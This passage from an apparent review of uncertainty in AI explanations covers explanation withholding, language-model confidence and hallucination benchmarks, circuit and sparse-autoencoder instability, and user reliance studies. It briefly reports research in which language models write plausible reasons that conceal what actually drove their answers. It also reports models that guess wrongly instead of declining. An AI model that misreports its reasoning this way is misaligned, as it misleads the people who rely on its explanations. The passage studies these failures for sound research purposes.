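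Both proposals treat high epistemic uncertainty as a problem but respond to it differently. Zhu and colleagues' rule gives an unusual applicant no explanation. Sokol and colleagues' search could still lead her from a record with high epistemic uncertainty to one with low epistemic uncertainty. Its advice might be reliable even if the reasons for the original refusal are not.

### Deciding which explanations are worth computing

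Zhu and colleagues offer little evidence that withholding removes the right explanations. They show that lowering the threshold for epistemic uncertainty withholds more explanations, but this would happen whether or not those explanations were bad. They also show the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. In one case, a handwritten digit, the counterfactual for a network trained on only 2,000 images was meaningless. Single cases like this do not show how often a withheld explanation would have been good.

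Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, provide figures from which one can work this out. They propose calculating epistemic uncertainty before running the explainer, because LIME may need 5,000 predictions for one explanation while an uncertainty estimate may need only 50. If *m* is the number of predictions for the estimate, *d* the number for the explanation and *ν* the share of explanations skipped, the cost relative to explaining everything is

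*m*/*d* + (1 − *ν*)

In this example, skipping half the explanations reduces the computation to 0.01 + 0.5 = 51% of the original amount. With a random forest, estimating uncertainty takes almost no extra computation because the trees' separate predictions are already available.

They suggest two opposite uses for the estimate. A bank that has to explain every decision could use more computation to explain uncertain cases, while a bank with a limited budget could skip explaining them. Their experiments on computation and quality test only skipping. More computation would reduce only the explainer's sampling noise.

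The main evidence comes from random forests explained with SHAP. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the inputs and called an explanation stable if about 85% of feature pairs kept their order of importance. Their precision and recall figures imply the following shares of stable explanations:

| Explanations | Wine quality | Types of bean | Types of rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 81% | 88% |
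| Given, if the most uncertain 10% are withheld | 65% | 89% | 94% |
| Withheld 10% | 62% | 11% | 33% |
| Given, if the most uncertain 50% are withheld | 74% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Withheld 50% | 55% | 63% | 75% |

For beans, withholding a tenth of the explanations removed mostly unstable ones. For wine, the withheld tenth was almost as stable as the rest. Mikriukov and colleagues explain that, partly because the quality scores are subjective, epistemic uncertainty varied much less between wines and so could not separate the cases well. Withholding half the explanations made the remaining ones more reliable in all three datasets, but most of those withheld were stable too. However, with a neural network and LIME, withholding half slightly lowered the average stability for wine, from 0.75 to 0.73 out of a maximum of 1.

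Some other results are weaker than they sound. For photographs of tomato leaves, Mikriukov and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between epistemic uncertainty and the stability of explanations, but they calculated it from averages at several levels of noise. Any two quantities that steadily move in opposite directions as noise increases would have that correlation, even if uncertainty did not help to identify which photographs had stable explanations.

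They also tested whether explanations identify the features that the model uses. Replacing the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values changed predictions more when epistemic uncertainty was low, and they take this as a sign that those explanations are more accurate. But a confident prediction also starts further from even odds, so it has more room to change. A probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, while one of 55% has log-odds of only 0.2, so replacing the right features may change the second prediction little.

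Some models have no uncertainty estimate of their own that is quick to compute. These include many built by gradient boosting, which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. Mikriukov and colleagues estimate uncertainty for these models with a separate random forest. They warn that the forest may be uncertain about different inputs from the model that makes the decisions, in which case the bank could withhold the wrong explanations.

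### The case for and against withholding

The best argument for withholding an explanation is that a bad one can do harm. It may persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis or lead an applicant to spend years improving the wrong part of her record. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) accept this argument but doubt that uncertainty is a good way to find bad explanations. A model can be confident and accurate while relying on a feature it should not use.

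They tested this with a model that estimates how likely a football shot is to score. People who knew football rated SHAP explanations for 1,050 shots, with five people rating each. They measured how often each method ranked a well-rated explanation above a badly rated one, where guessing would give 0.5. The model's confidence scored 0.46, similarity to the training data scored 0.39, and a program trained on some of the ratings scored 0.64. On data about sleep, with simulated judgements instead of human ones, confidence scored only 0.24, so the explanations of confident predictions tended to be worse.

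These results are compatible with those of Mikriukov and colleagues, who measured epistemic uncertainty directly and judged explanations by their stability. An explanation can be stable and describe the model correctly but still seem wrong to a football expert, perhaps because the model itself is wrong. A bank may therefore be able to use low uncertainty to find explanations that would change little if the input changed slightly, but it cannot assume that they are good in other respects.

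Proposals for withholding explanations also differ in what happens to the decision. In Stradiotti and colleagues' proposal, the model withholds its prediction along with the explanation and passes the case to a person. Zhu and colleagues' rule withholds only the explanation. If a bank followed this rule and still let the model decide, it could refuse an applicant with an unusual record without telling them why.

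Epistemic uncertainty tends to be high for people who are rare in the training data, such as recent immigrants applying to a bank that has mostly lent to people with long local credit histories. These applicants may need an explanation most, because they have good reason to challenge an automated refusal. The European judgment on the Austrian phone customer gave her a right to an explanation she could challenge. Telling her that the model lacked relevant training data would help her contest its competence, but it would not reveal which parts of her record had counted against her.

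Withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high could conceal a serious fault in the model. Mikriukov and colleagues added meaningless random features to the data and retrained the models. SHAP then gave these features a larger share of the attributions when epistemic uncertainty was high. Mikriukov and colleagues regard those explanations as less reliable, but the explanations were correct if the model really used the random features. In that case, a bank that withheld them would hide the fault from the people it affected most.

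Whether to withhold an explanation therefore depends on whether it is meant for scientific inquiry or for auditing the model. Zhu and colleagues' argument is convincing for inquiry, and for advice whose end point is uncertain. It is much weaker for someone already refused on the basis of the model's output, since an explainer can describe what led to that output even when the model is badly informed.

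Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that, instead of withholding an explanation, a bank could give every explanation together with its uncertainty. The bank can also explain why a model declined to decide. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proposes explanations for linear models that can decline, using the smallest set of feature values that accounts for the result. An applicant could then learn which parts of her record caused her case to go to a person.

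## Uncertainty in explanations of language models

A bank may use a language model to answer customers' questions. The model is a very large neural network that writes text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and draws each piece from a probability distribution. If a customer asks the reasons for an answer, the model writes them in the same way, and if she asks how sure it is, it also writes a percentage that way. Researchers can also look inside the network for the mechanism that produced the answer. The earlier categories of uncertainty, which suit a model that predicts repayment from a table of features, fit language models poorly.

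### Ambiguous questions and many right answers

A customer who asks "How much do I still owe?" may want the outstanding balance or the sum of her remaining payments, including interest. Input uncertainty, as defined for features, is doubt about the true value of something on record. Here every word is recorded correctly, and the doubt is about what she meant. She knows what she meant, so the doubt is not due to chance, and asking her will resolve it, whereas training on more text won't.

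Outputs cause a different problem, because different texts can have the same meaning. For example, the customer would learn the same thing from "Your fixed rate ends on 3 May" and "3 May is the last day of your fixed rate". If the model is equally likely to write either, the entropy method still gives 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as for a fair coin. If she asks for ways to save money, even replies with different meanings may all be right.

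The third difficulty is cost. Few organisations could afford to train an ensemble of twenty leading language models, though twenty small networks are cheap to train. Researchers usually sample many answers from one model instead. The entropy split treats that model as an ensemble with one member, so the epistemic part is always zero and all the variation between the answers counts as aleatoric, whatever caused it. The amount of variation also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less probable.

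### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

A model generates the words "I am 90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing in this process ties the figure to how often such answers are correct. To check the model's calibration, users have to collect many answers that it labelled "90% sure" and count how many are correct. If only 70% are, they can adjust the figure, but only for questions like those they checked.

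A program can also read the probability the model assigned to its text. This probability depends on the wording. If the model always gives the same date but is equally likely to write it in either of two ways, each version has a probability of only 50%. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, describe approaches based on stated confidence or word probabilities as heuristic because they have no statistical guarantee.

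Comparing repeated answers removes some of the dependence on wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and later methods built on it. Their method samples several answers, groups two answers together if each implies the other, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model answers the question about the fixed rate ten times, writing "3 May" four times, "the third of May" four times and "3 June" twice. The entropy of the wordings is 1.52 bits, but the entropy of the meanings is 0.72 bits.

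The semantic entropy of 0.72 bits may arise because the customer has two loans with different dates, which makes the question ambiguous, or because the model lacks the information and is guessing. Agreement among the answers doesn't show that they are correct, since a model that gives the same wrong date ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. For a request such as "suggest a way to save money", high semantic entropy may only mean that there are many good suggestions.

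### How often leading models guess

For factual questions with one right answer, a simpler test is whether a model declines when it cannot answer correctly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs such a test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the probability that a given answer is wrong. The table shows how much the two can differ. It combines figures from Artificial Analysis with those in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The net score in this test is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the missing entries can be calculated. The last column excludes partial answers.

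| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more of the questions. For someone reading a single answer, the last column is the relevant one.

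The rates are not falling steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% on a revised set of questions. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than its predecessor when it lacks the answer, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than it does.

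A model's willingness to guess also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

This test comes close to measuring how a model handles epistemic uncertainty, partly because its questions involve little uncertainty of other kinds. For the October version, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous questions and removed questions that had become too easy. A bank's customers will still ask ambiguous questions, and the rates don't measure how a model responds to them.

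### Stated reasons

A language model's stated reasons can vary between runs, just as its answers can. A model that recommends refusing an application may cite a short credit history in one run and low savings in the next. SHAP's attributions can also vary between runs, but they estimate a defined quantity, so more sampling brings them closer to it. A written reason does not estimate any defined quantity. If the model cited credit history in 60 of 100 runs and savings in the other 40, that would not show that credit history was 60% of the cause.

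A language model may give the same reasons for an answer every time, even if those reasons have nothing to do with what produced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct option was always A. This made the models choose A more often, and they wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why an explanation can't be judged by its text alone. It has to be tested by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, if a model cites an applicant's short credit history as the reason for its recommendation, but makes the same recommendation when the history is long, the short history was probably not the reason.

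Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the answer, but how much it does is uncertain. For example, if a model recommends refusal 95% of the time after writing a particular chain of reasoning and 94% of the time with no reasoning, the 95% rate is weak evidence that the reasoning influenced the recommendation.

### Prediction sets for reasoning models

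Conformal prediction is hard to apply to free text, because nobody can list every possible answer and test each one. Li and colleagues build the prediction set from sampled responses instead, each consisting of reasoning and an answer:

1. Sample a response, and keep it if the average log-probability of its words exceeds a first threshold.
2. Stop if the best response in the set exceeds a second threshold for the same measure, and if the probability of its answer, given its reasoning, exceeds a third.
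3. Otherwise return to step 1, up to a limit of 16 samples.

They choose the thresholds using 1,500 questions with known answers. A set fails if it contains no response with both the correct answer and acceptable reasoning. They keep only the combinations of thresholds that a statistical test indicates have a failure rate below a permitted level, and use the one that gives the smallest sets. If no combination passes, the method returns nothing.

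Li and colleagues tested their method on models that answer questions about images, using arithmetic problems from CLEVR-Math and school science questions from ScienceQA. They set maximum failure rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, and the method's observed rates stayed below these limits, while those of CP-Router exceeded them in several settings. At the 40% limit on CLEVR-Math, their method's sets contained 2.76 responses on average, compared with 5.00 for CP-Router.

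Small sets are less impressive when the method may fail this often. A bank that told a customer "one of these three answers is right" could be wrong four times in ten. The third threshold also has the same weakness as the 95% in the example above, because it measures how probable the answer is after the reasoning, not how much the reasoning contributed. The guarantee covers reasoning that meets an outside standard of acceptability, but such reasoning may not reflect what happened inside the model.

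The same paper also explains the sets, using training data rather than features of the question. For questions where the set lacked a supported correct answer, the method searches for training examples that would add one. Each example gets a Shapley value, which is the average change in the set's success when that example joins others in training. The method then scores individual reasoning steps within the selected examples in the same way. Exact values would require retraining the model an enormous number of times, so the method samples the orders in which examples join and approximates the retraining.

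To allow for sampling error, the method subtracts a margin from each estimated value:

2√(ln(2*n*/*δ*)/(2*M*))

Here *n* is the number of candidate examples, *M* the number of sampled orders and *δ* the permitted probability of error, 0.25 in the experiments. With 100 candidates and 100 orders, the margin is 0.37, and subtracting it reduces an estimated value of 0.43 to about 0.06. With 1,000 orders, the same estimate is reduced to 0.31. The method selects examples from the top of the ranking until these reduced values add up to one minus the permitted failure rate.

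| Model and explanation | Success rate | Success rate with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| LMM-R1, training examples | 0.833 | 0 |
| R1-Onevision, training examples | 1.000 | 0 |
| LMM-R1, reasoning steps | 0.875 | 0 |
| R1-Onevision, reasoning steps | 0.750 | 0 |

A run succeeds if the selected examples or steps are enough to bring a supported correct answer into the set. The theory requires a success rate of at least 75%, and every measured rate reaches it. But Li and colleagues ran each experiment only eight times, and six successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 97%. They also tested the explanations at only one permitted failure rate, 50%.

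The guarantee for these explanations weakens when examples work only in combination. Suppose two training examples together bring the right answer into the set, but neither does so alone. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5. At a permitted failure rate of 50%, the method could stop after selecting just one of them, leaving the right answer out. The theorem allows for this with an extra error term, but here that term is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 100%.

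Even so, the training examples that repair a failed set are direct evidence of what the model needed to learn, which uncertainty attributions do not provide.

### Circuits that change with the data

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model by its internal workings instead of the text it produces. One common explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers replace the signal a connection carries with the signal from a changed input. If the original prompt is about a war that began in 1732, the changed one might give another year. The connection's score is the resulting change in the output. Researchers average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

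Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this procedure as an estimate from a sample and ask how much the estimate varies. They used three small language models and three tasks: working out which person in a story receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a later year. For each, they drew 100 new samples from the prompts and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one.

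| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Share of inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New sets of prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. New sets of prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is odd because resampling is meant to imitate new data. The 0.56 may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit depends on the sample. The disagreement with the full model is more worrying, because a circuit whose output differs from the model's for 44% of inputs is a poor explanation even if it is stable.

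The scores vary from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Because exact scores are slow to calculate, researchers usually approximate them, and the standard deviation of the approximate scores often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard deviations to about 5% and 10% of the mean. That would be precise enough for a list of scores, but a circuit either includes or excludes each connection. If the cut-off is 0.10 and two connections average 0.101 and 0.099, a different set of prompts could easily reverse which one is included.

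The method's settings made an even larger difference. On the task with years, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined the scores and what they substituted for the original signals. The Jaccard index fell to 0.09, because the two circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three. They disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either. An index of 0.07 on the story task is weaker evidence, because those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs.

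Some of these differences come from asking different questions, not from uncertainty. Researchers ask one question when they replace a signal with an average and another when they replace it with the signal for another year, just as they change the question when they widen LIME's neighbourhood. Méloux and colleagues accept this for the strength of the change, and recommend reporting how the circuit depends on it. They also tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 20 connections each have an index of about 0.8 when they share 18 connections.

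### Many correct accounts of one network

More data may make circuits more stable, but it may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough for a program to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

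There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. These give the same results through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took a network that computed XOR and ran every part that connected the inputs to the output as if it were a network of its own. They found 85 such circuits that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

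Méloux and colleagues call this multiplicity non-identifiability, meaning that the criteria for a correct explanation do not narrow the candidates to one. It is neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, because the researchers had all of the network's weights and nothing about it was random or unknown. It also differs from the Rashomon effect, which involves several good models, because here there is only one model. More data would not resolve it, although stricter criteria might.

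The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because they count two accounts as separate even if they differ only in one small detail. Tiny networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. However, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This doesn't prove that large language models have the same problem, but anyone who claims that scale removes it needs to provide evidence.

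### Feature dictionaries that depend on the seed

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of features and rebuilds each of a language model's internal signals from only a few of them. Researchers hope that people can understand these features, such as one that responds to percentage signs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same signals in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because the features have no natural order, an algorithm paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Each feature has two sets of weights, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the signal. They counted a feature as shared only if both sets gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least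 0.7, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction.

By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries raised the overlap only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them did not appear in the other eight.

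The unshared features were harder to describe on average than the shared ones, but many had good descriptions, so they were not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. A single dictionary therefore misses features that people would find meaningful.

Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. An older autoencoder design, which penalises the total strength of the active features, gave more consistent results than the newer one, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier work on the older design with smaller dictionaries had found that over 90% of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary that works well does not necessarily have reproducible features.

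### Useful without being unique

An account of a mechanism may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues themselves offer the reply that if an explanation predicts what the model will do and lets people control it, other explanations that do the same do not undermine it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Paulo and Belrose take a similar position on dictionaries, which they regard as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

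The reply works for some purposes. Suppose a bank finds a feature that responds to foreign surnames, switches it off, and confirms on new applications that surnames no longer affect the recommendations. The repair is useful even if training the dictionary with a different seed would not have produced that feature.

A feature dictionary cannot establish that something is absent from a model if another training run could produce a different dictionary. If a bank tells a regulator that its model ignores nationality because no feature in the dictionary represents it, a dictionary trained with another seed might contain one. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie, which requires the list to be complete. Uniqueness also matters to someone who wants to know how the model reached a particular decision, since incompatible accounts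 cannot all describe what happened.

Whether an explanation is useful also has to be tested. A circuit that gives a different output from its model on 44% of inputs does not predict the model's behaviour well, so it cannot be defended as useful.

### Which uncertainties these explanations can represent

| Explanation | What it can represent now | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Overall output uncertainty, if someone has checked its calibration | Whether the cause is ambiguity, chance or ignorance |
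| Agreement between answers | How widely one model's answers vary in meaning | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |
| Stated reasons | Variation between runs | Whether the reasons produced the answer |
| Prediction sets with training examples | Output uncertainty, with a guarantee on average, and some of the training data that would reduce it | Ambiguity in the question, and the reliability of any single set |
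| Circuits | Variation due to the prompts and settings used in the search | Other circuits that fit equally well |
| Feature dictionaries | Variation between seeds | How uncertain the model's answer is |

None of these explanations treats ambiguity in the question as a separate kind of uncertainty. A customer whose question has two meanings gets a lower confidence figure or more varied answers, but she cannot tell from either that she should rephrase the question.

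Confidence figures, repeated answers and prediction sets indicate uncertainty about a model's answer, whereas resampled circuits and retrained dictionaries indicate uncertainty about an explanation of its internals. The circuits and dictionaries may vary widely even when the model gives the same answer every time.

Méloux and colleagues propose replacing the single circuit with a probability distribution over circuits, and their resampled circuits are a first approximation of it. This would be an explanation distribution like those defined for smaller models, except that the language model stays fixed. Including epistemic uncertainty about the model would require finding circuits in many separately trained language models, which, like building an ensemble, is impractical because of the cost of training them.

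## How people read explanations that carry uncertainty

A bank that knows exactly how uncertain its explanations are may still not know how a loan officer will use that information. She may accept the model's recommendation when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). A warning that makes her more sceptical of every recommendation reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so an experiment has to measure both.

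### Reasons, uncertainty and the user's doubt

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that people can quickly judge when to rely on an unfamiliar model if its outputs come with explanations and uncertainty estimates. People usually learn where a model fails by using it for a while. In military coalitions, the setting they are interested in, an analyst may have to use another country's software at short notice, on data unlike its training data.

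A model that identifies enemy vehicles in camera images illustrates the idea. In one case, the explanation shows that the model relied on a vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the result because she knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles. In another case, the pattern did not appear in the training data. The explanation might then be meaningless, but the analyst can see from the high epistemic uncertainty that she should not trust the classification. She can catch both errors only if she knows about the camouflage and the uncertainty estimate rises for unfamiliar images.

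Zhang and Hußmann (2021), in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, go further and argue that opacity bothers end users less than doubt about whether a particular output is correct. Most drivers do not know how their brakes work and do not care, because the car slows down whenever they press the pedal. A program that sorts email by a few simple rules is easy to understand, but its user still has to look for misfiled messages. Zhang and Hußmann call the user's doubt "output uncertainty", and it can persist however confident the model is. They would rather give people tools they can steer than finished answers to accept or reject. For example, a doctor searching for similar medical images could crop the picture to the region that matters and search again.

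Their argument is about people who work with a system, such as pilots and doctors. It does not extend easily to someone refused a loan. Even if she were sure the model had judged her correctly, she would still want to know what to change.

### Confidence and reasons tested separately

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested confidence and reasons together by asking 208 people to check eight claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict (true or false), a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of the model's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. The table shows how often participants used the verdict.

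| Verdict | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| High certainty | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Low certainty | 46% | 50% | 44% |

People used correct verdicts and high-certainty verdicts significantly more often. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and explaining the uncertainty did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

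These results show that people respond to a certainty figure, but not that it helps them. Warren and colleagues varied certainty and correctness independently. A wrong verdict was as likely as a correct one to have a high figure, so the figures could not help participants judge which verdicts were correct.

The certainty figures were also easy to misread. Warren and colleagues derived them from entropy. For one claim about windmills, the model's verdict was "false" with 31% certainty. If certainty is one minus the entropy in bits, this corresponds to a probability of about 81% for "false", but a reader could take it to mean that the claim was probably true. Some participants also found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. The explanation for the windmill claim listed one passage that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it.

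Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This fits Zhang and Hußmann's view that users mainly want to know whether an output is correct. But explanations partly replaced checking the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

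Other experiments have also found little benefit from explanations alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that a model was right about 76% of the time. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but having the system ask them questions did.

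Explanations may help experts more than other readers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies on the effects of showing a system's certainty. In one of them, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts. This fits Tomsett and colleagues' example, since only someone who knows about camouflage can see what is wrong with the model's reason.

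### Learning what a confidence figure means

A confidence figure can be useful even when it is badly calibrated, if people can learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw a program's guess about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that guess. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence figure.

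| Confidence figures | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher confidence meant more errors | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the program and *w* is their sensitivity to its confidence. Each round of feedback changes both numbers. The average starting values were 0.60 and 0.69, so people would initially take a stated confidence of 50% as 65%, and one of 10% as 29%. To correct for overconfidence, they mainly have to lower *b*. When the confidence figures are reversed, they have to make *w* negative. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in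 each of the other groups.

Consistent overconfidence is therefore a smaller problem than it seems, but only where people get quick and complete feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have. The experiment also made the figures unusually informative, since an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. Tomsett and colleagues' analyst has no time to learn, so the figure has to be calibrated from the start.

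### Numbers, words, intervals and plots

The same uncertainty can affect people differently depending on how it is presented. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Cao and colleagues found that frequencies, such as "wrong in 2 of 10 similar cases", helped people adjust their reliance on the AI in a skin cancer screening task and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's first opinion.

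Expressing uncertainty in words has had less consistent effects. In *But it sounded confident*, people rated a medical chatbot as confident whether its advice was phrased firmly or tentatively. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging led people to accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate. The exact wording also mattered in an earlier study cited by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, where "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". These experiments used different tasks, so they do not show whether words or numbers work better.

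An interval shows how far off an estimate might be, but people can misread it, as some did with the error bars in the wine study. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations giving a range of values that would change a decision, instead of a single value. Such a range does not necessarily express uncertainty. Compared with no explanation, the ranges significantly increased reliance on the model, but only when participants could see all the important features, and greater reliance is an improvement only if the model is right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible, so a doctor who sees three possible diagnoses cannot tell whether one is far more likely than the others.

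Researchers who study plots sometimes disagree about what a correct reading would be. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) describes two experiments on hurricanes and oil rigs. To answer correctly, participants in the first had to assume that a rig more likely to be hit would not suffer more damage, while those in the second had to assume that it would. A wrong answer may therefore be due to a confusing question rather than a bad plot.

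Uncertainty about a language model's answer can be shown in different places. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers that a language model had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single number for the whole answer, a number for each step in a diagram of the argument, or shading on individual words.

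| Result | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading individual words significantly increased agreement overall, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw uncertainty for each step clicked on a link to check the answer for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a benefit if the uncertainty estimates were reliable, but the researchers did not select answers for the quality of these estimates, and they note that such estimates are often overconfident.

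The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail, because each version also used a different display and a different way of estimating uncertainty. The shading, for example, came from word probabilities, which depend partly on phrasing. A reader who sees a fact in unshaded words may wrongly conclude that it is certain.

### Whether readers can use the two kinds

People may already distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty without knowing the terms. Tomsett and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" for epistemic uncertainty, and "chance" and "probability" for aleatoric. If so, "we are 50% confident that you will repay" and "there is a 50% chance that you will repay" may give an applicant different impressions. The second would be the better wording if the bank has seen thousands of similar borrowers and half of them repaid.

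In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians about software that prescribes drugs and passes uncertain cases to a person. They described one case where the evidence did not clearly favour any treatment and another where the system had seen too few similar patients. They did not name the two kinds of uncertainty. About 60% of the clinicians said the cases required fundamentally different approaches, 10% saw minor differences, and 23% would have handled both the same way.

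| What the clinician wants to see | Aleatoric case | Epistemic case |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options | 71% | 37% |
| No recommendation | 15% | 47% |

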